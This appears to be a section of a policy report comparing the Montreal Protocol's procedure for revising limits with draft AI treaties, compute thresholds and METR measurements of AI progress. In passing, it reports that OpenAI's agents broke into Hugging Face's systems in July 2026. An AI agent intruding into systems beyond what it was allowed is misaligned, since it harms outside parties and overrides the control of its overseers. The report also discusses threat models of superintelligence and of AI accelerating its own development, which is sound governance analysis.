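Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added their own. Most earlier proposals set a compute threshold above which rules would begin to apply, ranging from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's draft to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Several would have let only an international laboratory work above a second, higher threshold. Many noted that thresholds would need regular revision. Heim and Koessler, whose case for compute thresholds influenced the debate in Europe, thought this might have to happen every couple of months, far more often than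 the ozone procedure allows.

Scholefield and her co-authors proposed a more limited use of the threshold. Development above it would require audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is why Scholefield and her co-authors call the treaty conditional. The most important decision would concern a particular model, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide on critical uses of methyl bromide one application at a time.

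Such a treaty could respond quickly to a dangerous model, but it would rely heavily on tests that are still immature. Britain's own institute has said its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, pointed out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He proposed first identifying the evidence that would persuade governments to stop development, such as a controlled trial with beginners, and then designing tests to produce it.

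Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that a model was safe. An institute would order pauses more often under this rule than if it had to prove danger, because uncertain results would stop development instead of letting it continue.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, think that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They described their numbers as best guesses.

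| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

People could go on using existing models, even those such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, that exceed the new ceiling.

The parties could change the thresholds after the treaty took effect. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Few governments would have a say in changes so that the agreement could respond quickly. The two countries would have equal votes, which would give each a veto. Other powerful states could join the council later, but most members of the agreement would be bound by limits that a handful of governments could change. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, developing countries as a group have a veto.

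Scher and colleagues also explained why lowering a threshold would not be enough. The computation needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, so a company could train it without any monitoring. The same problem affects their limit on hardware, under which nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. To give the same protection, that limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter.

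They would also restrict research, so that the thresholds do not have to keep falling. The ban would cover work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admitted that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that governments could abuse the monitoring, and that the political will for the treaty did not exist. Their argument depends on the threefold rate continuing, but a fixed threshold would last only a few years longer if the fall were slower.

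The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. The suggested conditions for ending them include a years-long record of solved problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence.

### Agreeing on when to loosen a limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke assumed that the NATO countries and China had agreed to cap training computation, and asked what conditions should allow them to raise the cap. He judged possible conditions by whether they would track the real risk, whether members could verify them, how much freedom they left to states, and whether earlier treaties had used them.

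A fixed end date for the cap is easy to verify but has little to do with the risk, and companies could prepare for it. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety because more powerful models might behave differently, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is most closely related to the risk, but it is hard to measure. An expert council could judge that progress, though governments might not accept its view of which dangers matter most.

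Finke proposed postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. All members would then have to agree to them, or only a chosen group if unanimity seemed unachievable. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. If extraordinary events occurred, any member could leave at four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long.

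A cap that stayed the same for five years would become looser in practice. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a model trained at the cap after five years would be as capable as one that needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Finke accepted that AI would keep improving under his cap, but Scher and his co-authors aimed to stop that improvement.

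The next table sets the two drafts with the clearest rules beside the ozone treaty's.

| | Ozone adjustment | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All parties | An Executive Council, at first of two | All members, or a chosen group |
| Agreement needed | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority of each group of countries | Both, while the council has two members with equal votes | Unanimity, unless the treaty names a smaller group |
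| Expected direction | Tighter, with some loosening | Held or tightened, then lifted | Looser |
| If they cannot agree | The existing schedule continues | The existing threshold presumably continues | The treaty ends unless members extend it |

What happens when parties disagree, shown in the last row, may matter more than the majorities. The cuts that the ozone parties have already accepted still take effect, so a government that wants weaker rules gains nothing from a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted no limits could refuse every proposed condition and wait. He accepted this partly because governments are more reluctant to join a treaty that is hard to leave. That may be true at the start, but the plan gives reluctant members the stronger position at every renewal.

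### Which parts of the Montreal Protocol these authors mean

Researchers who mention the ozone treaty when discussing AI have so far drawn on two features other than its adjustable limits. In a 2023 paper on international institutions for AI, Lewis Ho and colleagues named the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, along with the climate panel, as a possible model for an expert commission. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of what they described.

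Finke drew on the sequence of the ozone treaties, which began with a commitment to research in 1985 and added limits two years later. He described ozone loss as slow and roughly linear and AI development as fast and exponential, so he thought the same sequence would be too slow for AI. His plan puts the restrictions first but still defers one hard question, the conditions for relaxing them.

He also examined how eight sets of treaties end, and noted that no state had ever withdrawn from the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol. But he looked only at the withdrawal clause, Article 19. The rule closest to his question is in Article 2, which lets the parties loosen a limit, as they did for HCFCs in 2018, without ending the treaty or letting anyone leave.

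## What the ozone and AI cases share and where they differ

The AI rules now in force have some of the ozone treaty's parts, but none has all of them. The table compares them and also includes treaties that exist only as drafts.

| | Ozone treaty | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Company policies | Draft AI treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Production and consumption, weighted by damage | None, but training above 10²⁵ FLOP brings duties | None, but training above 10²⁶ FLOP brings duties | None, but tested abilities call for safeguards | Training computation |
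| Who assesses | Experts whom governments nominate | AI Office, with a scientific panel | Department of Technology | The company | A new agency or council |
| Who may change the limit | The parties together | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature | The company | An agency, a council or all members |
| How a change becomes binding | Binds every party about eight months after adoption | Binds companies three to six months after adoption | New statute | The company adopts it | Mostly unsettled |
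| Direction so far | Tighter, with a few loosenings | No change | No change | Both ways, with some promises dropped | Not in force |
| Check on compliance | Reported data, air measurements, trade suspension | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The attorney general can seek penalties | The company's own reports | Inspections and monitoring of chips |

The parties to the Montreal Protocol limit the harmful chemicals and can lower the limit to zero. The AI rules in force do not cap training compute. A company that trains a model past 10²⁵ FLOP takes on duties in Europe, but it may still train one with ten times as much compute. If the Commission lowered the threshold, more companies would have to test and report, but none would have to stop training. Only the draft treaties would restrict AI development the way the Protocol restricts chemicals.

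The checks on compliance also differ. Governments report their own chemical data, but air samples can expose a false report, as they did with CFC-11. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they need the developer's cooperation to learn what the model inside can do. Auditors get only the access that company policies allow, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

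### How much changes during one revision

The adjustment procedure's two six-month waits take at least a year by default, and the average time from proposal to binding limit has been about 14 months.

Chlorine levels changed little in that time. In 1989, while governments were preparing the London limits, the chlorine these chemicals had put into the lower atmosphere grew by 110 parts per trillion, or 2.9 per cent, according to NOAA. By 1992 yearly growth had slowed to 60 parts per trillion, or 1.6 per cent. Chlorine peaks in the stratosphere three to five years after it peaks in the lower atmosphere, so governments also had some warning, from measurements near the ground, of what the ozone layer would face.

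For AI, the best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then gave the tasks to the models. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

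Estimates of its growth differ. METR's original figure was a doubling every seven months (*METR Time Horizons*, 2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) published a version with more tasks, in which the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The table applies each rate to a procedure that takes 12 or 14 months.

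| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine in the lower atmosphere, 1989 rate | 24 years | 3% | 3.4% |
| Computation used to train leading AI models | 5–6 months | 4–5 times | 5–6.5 times |
| AI time horizon, original trend | 7 months | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| AI time horizon, recent estimate | 4 months | 8 times | 11 times |
| AI time horizon, January 2026 figure | 89 days | 17 times | 28 times |

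Suppose a government proposes a limit when the best models have a time horizon of two hours, and the limit takes effect 14 months later. By then, the best models will have a time horizon of eight hours if it doubles every seven months, as in the original trend, 23 hours if it doubles every four months, and 55 hours if it doubles every 89 days. With a 14-month delay in 1989, the amount of chlorine governments faced would have barely changed.

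The count also leaves out the time the experts need. In NOAA's chronology, the revisions of 1990, 1992 and 1995 each follow a scientific assessment dated one year earlier. About 18 months passed from the deadline for the panels' 1989 reports until the London adjustments took effect, and about 22 months from the 1991 reports until the Copenhagen adjustments did. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow 45-fold in 22 months.

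Two things make the comparison less one-sided. First, ozone-depleting gases last for decades, so every year of delay did harm that nobody could undo, whereas a company can withdraw a dangerous AI model as long as it has not published the model's parameters. Second, some rules don't need updating as AI advances. A law that required strict security for any model able to help a beginner make a biological weapon would mean the same in 2030 as in 2026. Slow updating matters most for rules that use a substitute measure such as training computation, because the link between that measure and the danger keeps changing.

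### How far to trust the AI figures

The time horizon is least reliable for the most capable models. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Just below that level, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals more than 14 months of progress, so the uncertainty about one model is as large as the progress AI would make during a whole ozone adjustment.

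Time horizons are also an uneven unit. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) goes further, arguing that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. If so, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially. Ozone-depleting potential has its own errors, but each kilogram of CFC-12 did the same damage however much of it companies made.

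Most of the measured progress comes from tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the update, also reports that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

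Records of ordinary work suggest much shorter horizons. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), used internal company data to calculate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. His figures depend on an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and employees probably give AI different work from the tasks in a test. But he is right that a test score is a poor guide to what a model does in an office.

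His evidence does more to weaken the steepest figures in the table than to support a 14-month procedure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Those gains took seven months, half as long as an average ozone adjustment.

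### Faster ways to revise

Parties to a treaty could avoid waiting for meetings by fixing its schedule years ahead. The ozone parties did this for CFCs, and the cuts took effect on the set dates without a further decision. They could do this because they knew where the schedule had to end and because the damage per tonne stayed the same. Anyone setting a schedule for AI would have to predict how quickly algorithms improve.

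A treaty might lower its compute threshold threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues used for the fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. If the real rate were fivefold, the threshold would be 4.6 times too high after three years. If it were twofold, the threshold would be 3.4 times too low and would cover many harmless models. Forecasters have not been good at predicting AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. A schedule would still be useful if the members could correct it, because the planned cuts would continue if they deadlocked.

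Limits tied to measured capability avoid the forecasting problem, but someone has to decide when a model has reached the limit. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

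In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold, but in early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had meanwhile spent 11 weeks inside the company, and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, included the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the same evidence to show that the company had already crossed it, though she had not seen the unredacted report. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

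A limit on CFC production left much less room for this, because a factory might lie about its output but the number was not open to interpretation. AI developers could also influence the measurement. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition a treaty sets for relaxing its limits, regardless of the condition's purpose. They would have the same incentive with a threshold that tightens the limits, and could aim to score just below it.

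Emergency meetings would help less than they seem to. The ozone parties held one in 2004, about four months after they failed to agree on methyl bromide. But the treaty text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, requires six months' notice before any meeting that adopts an adjustment, with no exception for urgent meetings. An AI treaty could leave that rule out, but governments would still need facts that companies hold, and would still have to agree when some of them had much more to lose than others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The EU's scientific panel held its special meeting on loss of control in October, and no rule had changed as a result by early November.

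The last option is to give a small body the power to change the limit. The European Commission can do this in three to six months, a tolerable delay, though a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 1.7 to 2.8 times in that period. But a short procedure does not ensure a prompt decision. The Commission has not changed its threshold, more than a year after experts recommended that it do so. A treaty could require the body to decide by a set date, with an automatic change if it did not. Governments may refuse to give anyone that much power over an industry they consider vital, and the arguments about consent to ozone adjustments would be harder to answer for a body that could change the rules every few months.

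### Why governments kept tightening the ozone limits

None of this would have helped if the ozone parties had not wanted stricter limits. The economic explanation for why they did starts with the gains to the largest consumer, the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used EPA estimates that the 1987 limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. If the United States had cut alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, 65 times the cost.

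He contrasted this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the climate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. One estimate put its cost to Americans at about $325 billion and its benefit at about $12 billion. These totals depend heavily on how economists value lives saved and harm in the distant future, and the Kyoto estimate predates much of the evidence on climate damage. But a gap this wide would remain even with large errors in the estimates, so it is easy to see why the Senate treated the two treaties differently.

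The costs of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals were low because substitutes existed or soon appeared. Each round of limits gave firms a reason to develop more substitutes, which lowered the cost of the next round. The substitutes also changed what producers wanted, since a company with a substitute to sell gains from a ban on the older product. There were few producers, so governments had few companies to persuade and few factories to watch.

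The trade restrictions discouraged countries from leaving others to pay. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once most of the market was inside the treaty, joining became the better choice for a government regardless of its views on ozone. The threat to restrict trade was credible because doing so protected members' own industries. The Multilateral Fund then covered developing countries' extra costs, since the benefits alone might not have been enough to persuade them to join.

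The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the treaty deserved less credit, since many countries had cut CFCs by more than it required before its cuts took effect. They thought these countries had acted in their own interests. That is plausible for the first cuts, which were cheap. It is a weaker explanation for China and India, which joined after the parties promised money and made it harder for non-members to get the chemicals.

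### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI development is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. According to the UN panel, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a treaty between two governments could cover most of that capacity. But the two countries are strategic rivals. Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is half the average time an ozone adjustment takes. A government with a lead that short has reason to fear any rule its rival might break in secret.

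Members could refuse to sell advanced computer chips to outsiders, which could take the place of the trade ban. Training a leading model requires large numbers of these chips, and few firms can make them. Some researchers have proposed a stronger version, in which members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI hardware and any member can halt the others' development by withholding its key. Finke did not assume that such a system would exist, and he thought that without it a great power would keep its word mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. A chip ban would also push outsiders to build their own factories, as the CFC trade ban could have done, although chips are much harder to make than CFCs.

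AI mostly lacks the cheap substitutes that CFCs had. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, but a company that has to give up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. The closest match is a model with the same useful abilities and better safeguards. Rules that require safeguards could therefore follow the ozone pattern, with each round encouraging cheaper methods for the next. This pattern could not work for caps on capability, because customers pay for capability.

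The two cases differ most in the balance of costs and benefits. Nobody has an estimate for AI that most governments accept. People who fear extinction would value a limit above any sum of money, while people who doubt the danger see mainly lost growth. Finke assumed that governments negotiating a cap would consider the danger comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, a belief strong enough to make states accept inspectors. He also assumed that they would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. Governments that held both beliefs would want a cap but fear being the only one to keep it.

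In the ozone case, the United States would have gained by acting alone. A country that acted alone to cap its AI models might lose its lead and still face the danger from someone else's models. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its own pledge to pause. The problem applies less to security rules or bans on particular uses, which protect a country's own people even if no one else adopts them.

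### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

In 2026 several leading developers asked for limits on their own progress. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). By December Amodei had written a second essay listing five things he thought a law should contain, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). OpenAI proposed tracking progress by its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It has also called for a law requiring developers to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

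AI developers' calls for a common pace resemble DuPont's call for a CFC phase-out in 1988, when the company had both new evidence of the damage and a lead in developing substitutes. These developers may also have mixed motives, since a slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. But DuPont's motives did not make its evidence wrong, and an industry that asks for rules at least removes one obstacle to them.

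DuPont, however, was asking for something its government already partly supported, because the United States had signed the treaty. In September 2026 Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Companies can start a voluntary agreement without his support, but it has no equivalent of the treaty's trade ban, and a company that leaves loses only goodwill.

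After a summit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This agreement is closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985 than to the Montreal Protocol, since it commits both sides to exchange information and sets no limits. The step from Vienna to Montreal took 30 months. Over 30 months, AI time horizons would grow 20-fold on the original trend and about 180-fold if they doubled every four months.

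### Whether gradual progress leaves enough time

People who expect a gradual takeoff reasonably argue that rules can catch up. If AI abilities rise step by step, governments will see weaker systems cause small accidents before stronger ones can cause large ones, and can correct their rules in between. Something like this happened inside OpenAI in 2026. The company reported that the recorded time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident.

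Several observers also expect progress to be slower than the steepest trends. Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year but expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and reinforcement learning's share of spending cannot keep rising for ever. Even so, the paper's median estimate put human-level AI only three years away.

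A gradual AI takeoff could still be fast. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who did much to develop the idea, defines a gradual takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. By that definition, the last stage could be over in less time than an amendment to the Montreal Protocol takes to bind its first members. In late 2026, Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said publicly that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, Mother Jones reported. He was speaking for himself. The magazine called warnings about the coming months an outlier even among people who fear such risks, most of whom expect them to be a few years away.

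Those who think rules will fall behind give two reasons. First, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that competition pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly, and that abilities often appear earlier than experts expect, so safety measures arrive late. Second, AI may speed up its own development. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If that is right, a compute threshold would miss most of the speed-up.

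Cotra calculated that if the effect keeps compounding, the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects the same kind of runaway growth in 2027. The timing table assumes a constant rate, so its figures would be too low if growth sped up this way. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, horizons would grow 128-fold during one average adjustment instead of 11-fold.

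The disagreement is largely about whether gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to judgement, such as choosing which research to pursue. METR said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). While that holds, human researchers limit the pace of progress, and governments have more time than they would if AI progress followed the steepest curves. METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more on its own, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year.

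Outsiders cannot check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The Ozone Trends Panel, whose findings preceded DuPont's change of position, was able to reanalyse nearly all the existing measurements.
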